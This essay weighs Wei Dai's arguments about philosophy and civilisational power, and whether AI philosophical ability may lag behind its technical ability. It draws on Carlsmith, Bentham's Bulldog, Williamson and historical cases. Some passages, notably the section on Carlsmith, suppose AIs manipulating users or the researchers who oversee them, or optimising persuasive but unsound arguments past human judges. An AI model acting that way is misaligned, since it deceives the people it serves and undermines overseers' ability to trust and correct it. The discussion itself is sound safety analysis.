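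Logic and science are evidence that philosophy helps, and perhaps that a civilisation needs it at some point, but they do not show that a civilisation has to keep doing it. A civilisation might use philosophy to arrive at the experimental method and then learn everything else from experiments. Of Dai's examples, only acausal extortion and trade came long after science was established.

### What counts as doing philosophy

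*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy in several ways. Its working definition is trying to answer questions for which one has no established method. It also describes philosophy as what enables people to cope with situations unlike any they have met before. Someone who faces a strange new ethical question can notice that she is confused and stop to think, instead of confidently applying old habits. Dai thinks philosophy may be able to solve problems of every kind, but very slowly. He compares it to a computer that may revise its output at any time. If the computer eventually stops revising and its last output is correct, it has solved the problem, but nobody watching can tell whether it has stopped for good.

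Because philosophy is so slow, Dai thinks it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. People once used philosophy to answer individual questions about nature, and later used it to work out how science should proceed. In the same way, they developed logic instead of arguing about each piece of mathematics, and decision theory instead of arguing about each decision. Of Dai's descriptions of philosophy, this one best explains how it could make a civilisation powerful, because a good method keeps producing answers after the argument that led to it is over.

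One commenter on the essay said that philosophy does not answer questions, but that philosophers are good at asking them and at separating out manageable pieces for a science to work on. Another replied that philosophy does provide answers, since physics is largely the philosophy of the material world. The claim that a powerful civilisation must be able to do philosophy depends little on who is right, because if no science can begin until someone has posed its questions well, a civilisation still needs people who can do that.

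In a later comment, Dai described philosophy as exploring a tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies. If every argument has three replies, the tenth round has 59,049. Philosophers have to judge which branches are worth following, and people who have read the same part of the tree still disagree about the conclusion.

A more precise definition comes from Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning entry in an essay competition. On this definition, philosophical reasoning is the search for an ontology, which is a set of concepts that lets people divide a subject into parts they can study separately. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the details of some system, and let H be a short list of higher-level facts about it. H is a good choice if, for someone who knows H, the details reveal almost nothing more about one another:

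P(L₁ | H, all the other details) ≈ P(L₁ | H).

For a spinning gear, H includes its speed and its material. Someone who knew neither could learn a lot about one tooth by examining another, but someone who knew both would learn little more, because the teeth differ only in small defects. A bad ontology fails when people extend it to new cases. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but to fit the experiments, phlogiston had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals.

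According to Ruthenis, finding H is philosophical reasoning, while using an H that someone has already found is not, even for a task as hard as designing a nuclear reactor. Philosophy as a discipline looks for an ontology of reality as a whole, and physics, chemistry, economics and psychology all have roots in it. Once a subject has its own concepts, people can specialise in it, and they stop calling it philosophy. This would explain why philosophy seems to have so few successes.

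The philosopher Timothy Williamson sees much less difference between philosophy and other fields. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), he argues that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. Philosophers can support a theory by showing that a few simple principles explain many separate facts. They also build models, which are precise descriptions of simplified cases. Computer scientists and economists use philosophers' models of what people know about one another's knowledge, and linguists use philosophers' methods for working out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words.

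*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, contrasts this view with Dai's and tentatively favours Dai's. One reply to the post was that logic and set theory give a rough formal account of how mathematics works, and a theory of learning based on the universal prior does the same for science, but philosophy has nothing remotely similar. If Williamson is right, premise 2 adds little to the familiar idea that powerful civilisations are good at science.

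In *What Is Philosophy?*, Sunday-Grève adopts Williamson's view that philosophy requires only curiosity and common sense, and that science and philosophy both come from the same natural pursuit of knowledge. Any curious species might therefore do philosophy. A civilisation without either quality would be unlikely to build spaceships.

The claim comes closer to being trivial as the definition of philosophy broadens. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* complained that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at metaphilosophy by definition, and that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. Ruthenis's definition of philosophical reasoning covers laboratory researchers and startup founders. Under that definition, premise 2 amounts to little more than the claim that a civilisation needs new concepts to become powerful, which hardly anyone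 would deny.

A narrow definition has the opposite problem. The British Academy describes academic philosophy as the "patient investigation of the concepts that make up the scaffolding of thought", such as truth, causation, consciousness and duty. Few people would credit philosophy departments with inventing the steam engine or the vaccine.

| What counts as doing philosophy | How the claim about power fares |
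|---|---|
| All abstract reasoning, or any search for new concepts | Almost true by definition |
| Explicit argument about general methods and concepts, such as what counts as proof or evidence, whoever does it | Open to historical test |
| The work of the academic discipline | Doubtful |

Dai's idea that philosophy produces methods suggests that explicit argument about methods and concepts counts as philosophy, whether or not professional philosophers are involved. The historical evidence below is relevant to the claim in that sense of "philosophy".

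### From philosophical argument to power

The route from logic to computing is one of the clearest cases in Dai's favour. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle made the earliest surviving systematic study of which arguments are valid because of their form alone. Gottlob Frege published a far more powerful logic in 1879 and tried to use it to show that arithmetic is part of logic. Bertrand Russell found that Frege's system led to a contradiction, and mathematicians began to look for safer foundations. One of their questions was whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements follow from the laws of logic. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none could. To do so, he had to define a mechanical procedure, and he described a single machine that could carry out any such procedure.

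The following year Claude Shannon showed that George Boole's nineteenth-century algebra of logic also describes electrical switching circuits. Shannon had learned the algebra in a philosophy course. Frege and Russell were trying to understand the nature of mathematics and had no plans to build a machine.

But computers might have appeared without them. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computing machine in the 1830s, before Boole or Frege published their logic, and Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941 without knowing Turing's work. Logic gave computing its theory and probably sped up its development, which is evidence that philosophy helps but not that it is necessary.

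The link between philosophy and natural science is older. In 1620 Francis Bacon argued that people should study nature through organised observation and experiment instead of relying on ancient authorities, and that the knowledge would give them power over nature. The early members of the Royal Society, founded in 1660, took him as an inspiration. Williamson's 2025–26 lecture *Is Philosophy a Science?* points out that people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries called physics "natural philosophy", but the name is weaker evidence, because "philosophy" then covered most systematic study.

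The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that ideas like Bacon's were central to the origins of modern growth. Between about 1500 and 1700, he argues, a small educated elite in Europe came to believe that people could understand nature and should use this understanding to improve their lives. Europe's political divisions helped, because a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another's territory, while books and letters carried ideas across borders.

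Mokyr's earlier book *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) explains how such ideas could affect growth. Craftsmen who know only that a technique works can improve it by trial and error, but they tend to run out of improvements. People who know why it works can tell which changes are worth trying, so one invention leads to another. In Mokyr's view, this is why growth continued in the nineteenth century instead of fading, as it had after earlier bursts of invention.

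This strongly supports the view that philosophy helps. Mokyr's account also gives some support to premise 3, since the ideas mattered only because people acted on them. In China, by contrast, the later Mohists studied logic, optics and mechanics around 300 BC, but their school soon died out and few people built on their work.

Ruthenis thinks that discovering new concepts depends more on a few individuals than other kinds of discovery do, and gives Shannon's theory of information as a plausible example. If that is right, a society could miss a crucial idea for centuries even if its craftsmen were as skilled as any other society's.

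It is less clear that science still needs philosophy once it is under way. In his lecture, Williamson says that the natural sciences mostly do quite well without anyone providing foundations for them. But Einstein said that reading the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach helped him question the idea of absolute time, which led to special relativity. Such cases show that philosophy can help an established science, but not that the science would have stopped without it.

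### Power from crafts, prices and conquest

Several of the inventors who began the Industrial Revolution were practical men with little formal education. Thomas Newcomen, whose steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, was an ironmonger. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a weaver, and Richard Arkwright, who made his fortune from a spinning machine, had been a barber and wigmaker. Mokyr accepts that science contributed little to the early cotton machines.

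The steam engine is less clearly a product of craft alone. In Newcomen's engine, steam condensed to leave a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Natural philosophers had discovered this pressure in the previous century, during a long dispute over Aristotle's doctrine that a vacuum is impossible. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew.

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that prices explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution. Labour in eighteenth-century Britain was unusually expensive and coal unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that replaced workers. If a machine saves 100 days of labour a year and costs as much to own and run as 60 days of British wages, a British employer gains 40 days' wages a year by using it. Where wages are half as high and the machine costs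 the same, an employer would save the equivalent of 50 days of British wages but spend 60. People there would have no reason to develop the machine, even if they were good at philosophy.

Some historians dispute Allen's account of wages. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, for example, found that English hand-spinners, whom the new machines replaced, earned very little. But even if Allen is right, his explanation is compatible with much of Mokyr's. Allen agrees that the steam engine depended on the science of air pressure. Because that science was available across Europe, he uses prices to explain why the British developed the engine. His argument shows that philosophy was not enough, but Britain may still have needed it.

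A society that became powerful without philosophy would be a better test of whether philosophy is necessary, and Song China (960–1279) may look like one. It had movable type, gunpowder weapons, magnetic compasses and a large coal-burning iron industry long before Bacon wrote about experiments. Artisans and officials developed much of this by trial and error. A society can therefore develop a lot of technology without the logic and experimental science that Dai credits to Western philosophy.

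Yet the Song was also one of the great periods of Chinese philosophy. Zhu Xi, its most influential thinker, taught people to investigate things to grasp the principles behind them, though he and his followers applied this mainly to classical texts and moral conduct. Song China is therefore evidence that a society can have plenty of philosophy without an industrial revolution, but not that it can be powerful without philosophy. Historians still disagree about why China did not industrialise first. Mark Elvin, like Allen, gave an economic explanation. He argued that in later centuries labour had become so cheap and materials so scarce that labour-saving machines were unprofitable.

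Some conquests are clearer cases of power that owed little to philosophy. The Mongols, who completed their conquest of the Song in 1279, had no comparable philosophical tradition and relied on Chinese and Persian engineers for their siege weapons. The Spanish overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of epidemics, steel, horses and local allies. A defender of Dai could say that neither the Mongols nor the Spanish were powerful in the sense he had in mind, since neither could have left the planet, but that standard would also rule out the West's domination of the Earth as an example.

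A commenter on Buhler's post also pointed to the violence of the West's rise, including genocides in the Americas, colonisation and two world wars, and to the harm done to animals in factory farms. The commenter said the West dominated because it was more powerful, not because it was more moral, but agreed that logic and science give a society power, through firearms, better ships and antibiotics. This objection therefore challenges premise 3 but not premise 2. Western societies acted on the philosophical results that made them stronger and often ignored arguments about how to treat others. If a society can become powerful this way, a powerful civilisation need not follow whatever moral truths it finds.

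Power may also lead to philosophy. Another commenter on the post suggested that civilisations with more resources can devote more of them to looking for the moral truth. Athens already had silver mines, extensive trade and an empire when Socrates was teaching there. Even if every powerful society had done philosophy, some might have taken it up because they had the resources to do so.

Some societies have borrowed the methods that made them powerful. Japan, for example, industrialised within a few decades of 1868 and defeated Russia in 1905, largely with science and technology from Europe and America. A society therefore doesn't have to do the original philosophy itself, but somebody has to, and a civilisation alone in its part of the universe would have nobody to borrow from.

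### What one planet can show

Dai's claim is about all powerful civilisations, but the evidence comes from one. Suppose someone gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that every powerful civilisation did philosophy first, and 90% to the hypothesis that only half of them did. If she then learns of one powerful civilisation that did philosophy first, the probability that all of them did rises to

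0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

Ten independent cases would raise it to about 99%, but one case changes little.

Even 18% is too high if the one case is the reasoner's own civilisation. Whether power requires philosophy is a philosophical question, so anyone who asks it belongs to a civilisation that does philosophy, even if most powerful civilisations do not. Our own history can show that philosophy is compatible with power and how it contributed here, but it is almost no evidence about civilisations that never took it up.

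One reply is that Earth provides several cases, since philosophy developed largely separately in Greece, India and China, and the peoples of the Americas had no contact with any of them. But modern science arose once and then spread around the world, so nobody will ever know whether another society would have reached it independently, or by what route.

Dai's best reply, which does not depend on counting cases, is that any civilisation that keeps gaining power will meet situations none of its methods were designed for, and must handle some of them correctly to gain more. On Dai's account, philosophy is how people handle such situations.

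Trial and error is an alternative, however. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon remove cyanide from bitter cassava through a process that takes several days. Generations of cooks developed the process without understanding the chemistry. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without any reasoning.

Trial and error requires many attempts, observable results, and survivable mistakes. The argument that a civilisation needs philosophy is therefore strongest for problems where it has only one attempt or cannot observe the outcome. Nobody knows how often a civilisation's power depends on solving such problems.

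### Whether acausal trade is evidence of power

Whether acausal trade works is one of these questions. A civilisation can never observe whether its distant partners helped it, so it could not learn to trade by trial and error. If such trade works, a civilisation could discover this only by reasoning, but this also means that the claim has no support other than reasoning.

This makes Dai's use of the example circular. Acausal trade shows that philosophy makes a civilisation powerful only if the trade works, and the case that it works is philosophical. To accept that case, one must already trust philosophy to find truths of this kind, as premise 1 says it can. Logic and science do not have this problem, because a computer works whatever its users think of philosophy.

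Defining good philosophy by its effects makes the argument circular in another way. The commenter who found metaphilosophy too broad also held that good philosophy should make people stronger, and that someone who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to find new forms of science very quickly or build organisations that last for generations. That is a reasonable thing to ask of philosophers. But if philosophy is good because it makes people stronger, then it is true by definition that good philosophy makes civilisations stronger.

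Dai relied little on ideas that he considered speculative. He could also say only that, if acausal trade works, a civilisation that understands it can gain resources that others forgo. A civilisation that has never considered whether it works has no chance of that gain. This argument is not circular, because it doesn't assume that acausal trade works.

The expected gain depends on how confident the civilisation is that the case for trade is sound. The earlier example with variable shares assumed that it was, and with a dependence of 0.5, A gave a fifth of its resources and expected a gain of 12%. If A thinks there is only a one in four chance that the case is sound, its effective dependence falls to 0.125, so it should give about 1.5% of its resources and expect a gain of 0.8%.

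A further problem with treating this gain as power is that A cannot use it to build ships or defend itself. The gain consists of things A values, such as happy animals, in a place A can never reach. At a dependence of 0.5, A is 12% better off by its own values, but it has only four-fifths of its resources left to compete with a neighbour that gave nothing away. Buhler expected civilisations that put anything ahead of expansion to suffer this kind of disadvantage. Acausal trade gives A more power in the sense of getting more of what it values, wherever that is, but less control over its surroundings, which is the kind of power the West had when it dominated the Earth.

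Acausal extortion supports the claim even less. A civilisation that has never thought of such threats will not give in to them, so it cannot lose resources by complying, though it may still be punished. If it learned enough philosophy to predict the threats, it could become a worthwhile target. It would then need more philosophy to find a reliable way to refuse, and decision theorists have not yet agreed on one.

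Research on program games gives modest support for premise 1, whether or not distant civilisations trade. Someone who rejects every argument for acausal trade can still accept the proof that two limited FairBots cooperate, and people found that proof partly because they were interested in decision theory. Philosophical speculation can therefore lead to results that others can verify. This doesn't show that a civilisation without those results would be less powerful.

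## Whether technical ability can grow without philosophical ability

Dai suggested that no civilisation becomes truly powerful without being able to do philosophy. He has also warned for years that AIs, and the civilisations that build them, could become very strong in science and technology while staying weak in philosophy. These views seem to conflict, because if the first is right, a civilisation that is weak in philosophy should never become powerful enough to worry about.

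### Reconciling Dai's two positions

Perhaps only lasting power requires philosophical ability, and a civilisation can do itself great harm before it has either. Suppose a civilisation's technology is ahead of its philosophy for 30 years, and in each of those years it has a 2% chance of making an irreversible mistake. Its chance of avoiding such a mistake for all 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Every civilisation that gains lasting power might then be good at philosophy, even though nearly half of those that entered this period made an irreversible mistake.

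Dai's writings support this reading best. After he published *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* in January 2024, a commenter asked what would go wrong if AIs did not become philosophically competent in time. Dai answered that efforts to align superintelligent AIs would fail, and that technology would advance faster than the wisdom people need to handle it. He added that developers would optimise AIs for persuasion, and people would not know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. He also imagined people locking in their current values to signal loyalty to a religion or an ideology.

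The example of locked-in values fits this reading less well. People who had locked in a mistaken ideology might still spread across many galaxies. They would have lasting power without being good at philosophy, and Dai's suggestion would be false. It is true only if philosophical mistakes eventually make a civilisation less powerful. Some would, such as a mistaken decision theory that led it to give in to every threat. But a civilisation that was wrong about which animals can suffer might expand just as fast as one that was right.

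Alternatively, a civilisation might need philosophy only to develop its methods, which an AI could then apply without being able to invent new ones. This fits Dai's description of philosophy as a way of finding faster methods, and it would explain how an AI could be excellent at science but poor at philosophy. But accepting this means giving up the stronger claim that a civilisation must keep doing philosophy to stay powerful.

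Dai also said he was very uncertain about the suggestion, so he may not have meant it as a firm view. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he asks what humanity's neglect of the subject implies about how philosophical competence is distributed among civilisations in the universe. He evidently thinks some may have much less of it than others.

Some people doubt that great technical ability and poor philosophy often go together. Dai described a civilisation that has an obedient AI and vast computing power, but cannot trust itself or the AI to do philosophy well. A critic replied that this would take an oddly narrow mix of abilities, since the civilisation would have to be wise enough to know its own weakness and coordinated enough that nobody in it had used the technology to build an AI that ruled everyone. The critic also thought it crazy to suppose that intelligence and philosophical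 competence are uncorrelated. Dai answered that even a far more competent civilisation might want to check its philosophy, because a mistake could waste the resources of an entire universe. The critic is probably right about the correlation, but two abilities can be correlated even if one regularly develops decades after the other.

### Capability and disposition

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith expects AIs to become capable of good philosophy by default. He works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks one of its main uses is to extend concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. For example, people roughly agree about what honesty requires between friends, but not about what it would require of an AI that could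 predict how a listener would react to every possible sentence.

Carlsmith divides the challenge into capability, which is whether an AI can do this kind of philosophy well, and disposition, which is whether it actually does it instead of some other kind. He expects capability because AIs that are better than humans at everything will be better at philosophy too, and because a superintelligence would know how humans would extend their own concepts. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to AIs that already surpass humans in every field. Dai is concerned about AIs that surpass humans in most fields but lag in philosophy. Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter, because people will use earlier AIs for safety research. He and Dai therefore disagree more about how dangerous the period before AIs become good at philosophy will be than about what AIs will eventually be able to do.

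Carlsmith worries more about disposition, and his main example is manipulation. Suppose a highly capable AI is unsure whether a way of influencing a woman would be manipulative. It can foresee that she will approve if it describes the plan one way and object if it describes it another way. Asking her does not settle the matter, because the AI must first decide how to put the question. It has to extend the concept of manipulation to a new case by itself, and it has to want to extend it as people would on reflection. Carlsmith also mentions decision theory, because AIs that got it wrong could cause catastrophes in conflicts and negotiations.

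He thinks most philosophical mistakes do far less damage, since people make them constantly and still get by. An AI also doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to see that humans would object if it killed them or lied about its motives. He therefore proposes first building AIs that avoid such obvious wrongs, then using them to help with the subtler problems. But he worries that the problem of manipulation can't be left until later, because the AIs helping with this research could manipulate the researchers.

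Carlsmith says "human-like" instead of "correct" because he suspects that some philosophical questions, especially in ethics, have no objectively right answer. Teaching an AI to answer them would then be more like raising a child in a culture than teaching physics. This weakens the hope that philosophical ability will grow along with general ability. An AI trying to predict the world has a reason to find the correct physics, but it may have no reason to adopt habits of reflection that are specific to humans, even if it understands them perfectly.

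### What evolution suggests

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AI can become capable at philosophy, without assuming that it is already better at everything. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He points out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, which solving Newcomb's problem did not help them do, yet it produced a general ability to reason that lets people discover philosophical truths. AI developers will aim at clear thinking about important subjects more directly than evolution did, so their AIs should eventually be better than people at discovering such truths.

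The essay gives "maybe 60%" odds that an AI could in principle answer the most important moral questions correctly. That estimate doesn't cover when this would happen, so it isn't a forecast of whether philosophy will keep pace with technology. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it likely that AIs will at least get closer to the right answers than humans have. The essay leaves open whether superintelligence would bring great philosophical ability without special effort. Better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, which would not help if it started from the wrong ones.

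The argument assumes that people already have a good deal of philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that Sleeping Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. Others are just as confident that the answer is 1/2, and at most one side can know it. Other examples are less controversial, such as knowing that stars continue to exist after they pass out of view, but Dai is not worried that AIs will get those questions wrong.

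The analogy is also better evidence about ability than about the pace of progress. Evolution gave people the ability to do both physics and philosophy, yet physicists have settled many questions in the past four centuries, while philosophers still argue about free will. If AIs resemble people in this respect, their technology will advance faster than their philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog replies that philosophers need no experiments, so AIs could make progress without waiting for laboratories. But without experiments, they would also lack a common way of finding mistakes.

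Another worry is that an AI without feelings might not grasp why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs pick up many human intuitions from their training text, and current models already agree that pointless agony is bad. If solving some problems turned out to require consciousness, people could build conscious AIs to work on them.

### If philosophy is one more science

Williamson's view that philosophy is a science gives a different reason to expect philosophical ability to keep up with technical ability. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that if he is right that philosophers use much the same methods as scientists, an AI that has mastered those methods should be able to do philosophy as well. The paper adds that if he is also right that philosophy advances through many small contributions instead of a few great leaps, thousands of copies of an AI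 could work on separate parts of a problem at once.

Williamson also recommends methods that would make philosophy easier to check. According to the abstract of *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), a talk about his recommendations, he prefers precision to profundity and wants philosophers to build formal models that make testable predictions and to respect other disciplines' findings. An AI could get useful feedback on this kind of philosophy. Decision theorists already work partly this way, since anyone can check what a theory recommends in the termite case, but they still have no test for whether the recommendation is right.

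Whether an AI would discover its mistakes matters more here than whether philosophy counts as a science. If an AI believed that 2 + 2 = 5, its programs would fail and its bridges would fall down, but if it adopted a false theory of what makes a life worth living, everything it built might still work. A commenter on the post said the difference is that people easily get stuck in wrong philosophical answers. The post's author leans towards Dai's view, but leaned towards Williamson's six months earlier.

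If Wittgenstein was right about philosophy, philosophical ability would be more likely to keep up with technical ability. He thought philosophy should clear up confusions in language rather than construct theories. Large language models are already good at criticising and clarifying prose, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make them better at it. But a civilisation will not learn from clearer prose how much of its resources to give to strangers it can never reach.

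### Why philosophy might lag

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy to a weakness of the image generators of the time, which produced beautiful landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. One explanation was that hands took up little of the training data and were often tiny or half hidden. Dai expected developers to eventually solve this, because anyone can recognise a bad hand, people understand how hands work, and developers can take more photographs of them. Good philosophy is also scarce in the training data, and much of what people label "philosophy" doesn't help. But nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, state the principles behind it or easily recognise success.

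In a comment added in 2025, Dai reported that image generators had become much better at drawing hands, although leading models still could not count the fingers in a picture. Three models counted ten and a fourth counted twelve, when the picture showed eight. Dai had predicted this kind of improvement in drawing for a problem with easy feedback. It is little evidence about philosophy, which on his account lacks that feedback.

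One commenter suggested that the landscapes were as bad as the hands, but people didn't notice. If so, the unevenness was partly in what viewers noticed. This makes the comparison with philosophy more worrying, since people could also miss an AI's philosophical mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that a lack of training data can mean that good examples exist but are hard to find, or that people cannot agree on which examples are good. Dai gave some credence to both possibilities.

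Suppose that philosophers compare two arguments, and each independently picks the better one 60% of the time. The majority of about 130 philosophers will then be right 99% of the time, so developers can overcome individual errors by consulting more philosophers. But if a shared bias leads each philosopher to pick the worse argument 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 99% of the time, and consulting more philosophers will only make the developers more confident in the mistake. Without an independent check, nobody could tell which situation they were in.

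Extra computing power may widen the gap between technical and philosophical ability. James Tillman's essay for Forethought, *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, discusses models that keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they did in training. He thinks such models can probably improve most where incremental progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics. A model searching for a proof can check each step, but a model thinking about ethics may spend a thousand times as long without any reliable sign that it is getting closer to an answer. Tillman expects the effect to spread to new fields as AIs learn to detect subtler progress.

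Developers also have less reason to work on philosophy. A customer who pays for a computer program can see whether it runs, but few customers will pay for a better answer to counterfactual mugging, and they couldn't tell whether they had received one. Developers would have more reason to work on philosophy if scientists began to get stuck on philosophical problems. In early 2024, Dai complained that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning. There are signs that companies already see some value in philosophers. Philosophy Now's *News* (2026) reported a "jobs bonanza" for them at AI companies. Hiring philosophers helps with the shortage of expert judgement, but it doesn't give them an agreed way to settle their disputes.

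### Dai's reply to Carlsmith

Carlsmith acknowledges these difficulties, noting that philosophers, especially in ethics, never get the kind of empirical feedback that forecasters eventually do. He thinks researchers can still make progress by collecting the best human examples, training AIs to evaluate philosophy, studying how AIs reason in new situations, and looking inside them for signs of whether their reasoning is trustworthy.

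Dai replied that Carlsmith had not given the difficulties enough weight. He thought it far from clear that these tools could make up for human feedback that is slow, expensive and not backed by a trustworthy standard. He doubted that human judgements would remain safe to rely on once a superhuman AI was optimising to satisfy them. He was also underwhelmed by the published results of scalable oversight, a family of methods in which people use AI assistance to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. He added that an AI might seem philosophically competent while missing important parts of how humans do philosophy.

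Dai's remaining objection was to copying human philosophy at all. People disagree so much, Dai argued, that many of their conclusions and methods must be wrong. Developers could train AIs in their own philosophical tradition, but that would impose it on everyone else without consent. Or they could have AIs reproduce the whole range of human traditions, including the mistakes. Dai rejected both options and any compromise between them. Carlsmith had compared the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to that of whose values it should serve, and left both open.

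The two also differ over what happens if AIs surpass humans in most fields while their philosophy is still poor. Dai thinks it would probably be too late to stop. He later allowed one narrow exception, if the AIs themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is a reason to pause. He expects them to lack this strategic understanding by default too, though it may be somewhat easier to provide than philosophical ability. In 2026, Forethought, which counted strategic competence as part of wisdom, interviewed him about whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs must lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science.

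Dai does not claim that the lag is certain. When a commenter on his 2024 essay asked how hard philosophy would be compared with other tasks, he said he was quite uncertain about many such questions, and that this left a lot of room for risk.

### Is philosophy a special case?

The same commenter argued that philosophy does not need separate treatment. People can train an AI to produce philosophy that looks good but is bad, but they can make the same mistake with economic policy. On this view, researchers would do better to work on the general problem of rewarding honest and competent behaviour. The commenter also doubted that people would hand over power to AIs they knew to be bad at philosophy, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics.

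Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. This is a good reason to care more about some philosophical mistakes, but it does not show that those mistakes need a different solution. Carlsmith's point about feedback distinguishes philosophy from economics more clearly. If an AI recommends a price control, economists can see whether shortages follow and use the result to improve their methods of evaluation, but no later result would show whether a theory of personal identity it recommended was right.

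The comparison with mathematicians has a similar weakness. People notice bad mathematics because someone can find the faulty step in a proof. They would notice that an AI is bad at philosophy only if they were good enough at it themselves or already agreed on the answer. They would spot crude mistakes, but an AI that was wrong about a disputed question could still persuade them.

### Learning from questions with answers

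Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to get around the lack of feedback. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so the first is to have human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce AIs slightly better than the graders. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on.

This works only if every generation can judge the one above it. If each round has a 5% chance of rewarding arguments that merely look better, the chance that eight rounds are all sound is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Recognising a good answer can also be as hard as finding one. To check that a chess move is the best available, a player has to examine much the same lines of play as she would to find it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work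 as well as it needs to.

The second proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules for forming beliefs. One AI might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another trusted general principles. They might also differ in how they weighed a theory's simplicity against its fit with the evidence. The developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the AIs that did best philosophical questions.

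The plan uses feedback where it exists, and it does not require anyone to recognise superhuman philosophy. Its weak point is the step from checkable to uncheckable questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the two kinds of question might call for different ways of reasoning, and that reaching the right moral view might depend on starting with the right intuitions.

Decision theory shows how this could happen. Two AIs might differ only in that one follows CDT and the other EDT. They could give identical answers to every question about physics, prove the same theorems about FairBot and forecast elections equally well. They would score equally on the tests, yet the CDT agent would refuse to trade with a distant civilisation and the EDT agent would agree. So Shulman's method, which can eliminate careless reasoners, cannot choose between careful ones who disagree only about questions the tests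 don't cover.

Researchers could partly test whether success in science carries over to philosophy by using questions that were once philosophical and later became checkable. For example, philosophers argued about whether matter consists of atoms long before anyone could find out. Researchers could train AIs with different constitutions only on what people knew in 1700, ask them many such questions, and see whether the constitutions that did best on the science of that time also did best on these. The test would leave out every question that has remained philosophical, and the methods of science may help least with those.

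Bentham's Bulldog also suggests trusting the AIs where different methods lead them to the same answer. How much agreement is worth depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose three AIs each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%.

If they all learned the same mistake from the same human texts, their agreement adds nothing, and the chance is still 70%.

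### What researchers have measured

Few people have measured how well AIs do philosophy, and many estimates are personal impressions. Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students or professional philosophers.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues asked Americans to rate ethical advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, the participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, and Dai fears that AIs will learn to produce advice that seems good whether or not it is sound.

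*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) measures skill separately from opinion. Some of its questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what an agent should do where the theories disagree. The researchers asked models from several companies both kinds of question. The models differed widely in their opinions, but each model's opinions were fairly consistent across different types of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also tended to be more favourable to EDT.

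This trend runs against the balance of opinion among philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39% favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes and 31% favoured taking one. More capable models may be right where many philosophers are wrong, or they may be reproducing the opinions of people who write about the problem online. One-boxers will tend to see the trend as progress, while two-boxers will tend to see it as a sign that philosophical judgement does not come with technical skill.

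## Whether civilisations that do philosophy would reach shared values or norms

Civilisations that are equally good at philosophy could still want different things. They might come to behave alike in either of two ways. Their values might converge, because philosophy reveals facts about what to prefer and successful civilisations discover those facts. Or they might keep different values and bargain, each acting partly for the others because it expects to gain. Dai distinguishes the two in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. When he imagines most intelligent beings sharing similar preferences, he says he does not mean that they have merged their preferences through "some kind of grand acausal bargain".

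Suppose two civilisations, M and T, each find a planet where simple life has begun. Mining the planet would be worth 10 units to either. M has concluded that such life ought to be left to develop, and cares about this for its own sake. T does not care, but distant civilisations do, and they could produce 30 units of what T values. If sparing the planet makes their help 50 percentage points more likely, T expects to gain 15 units by giving up 10. M and T both leave their planets alone, so an observer could not tell their reasons apart.

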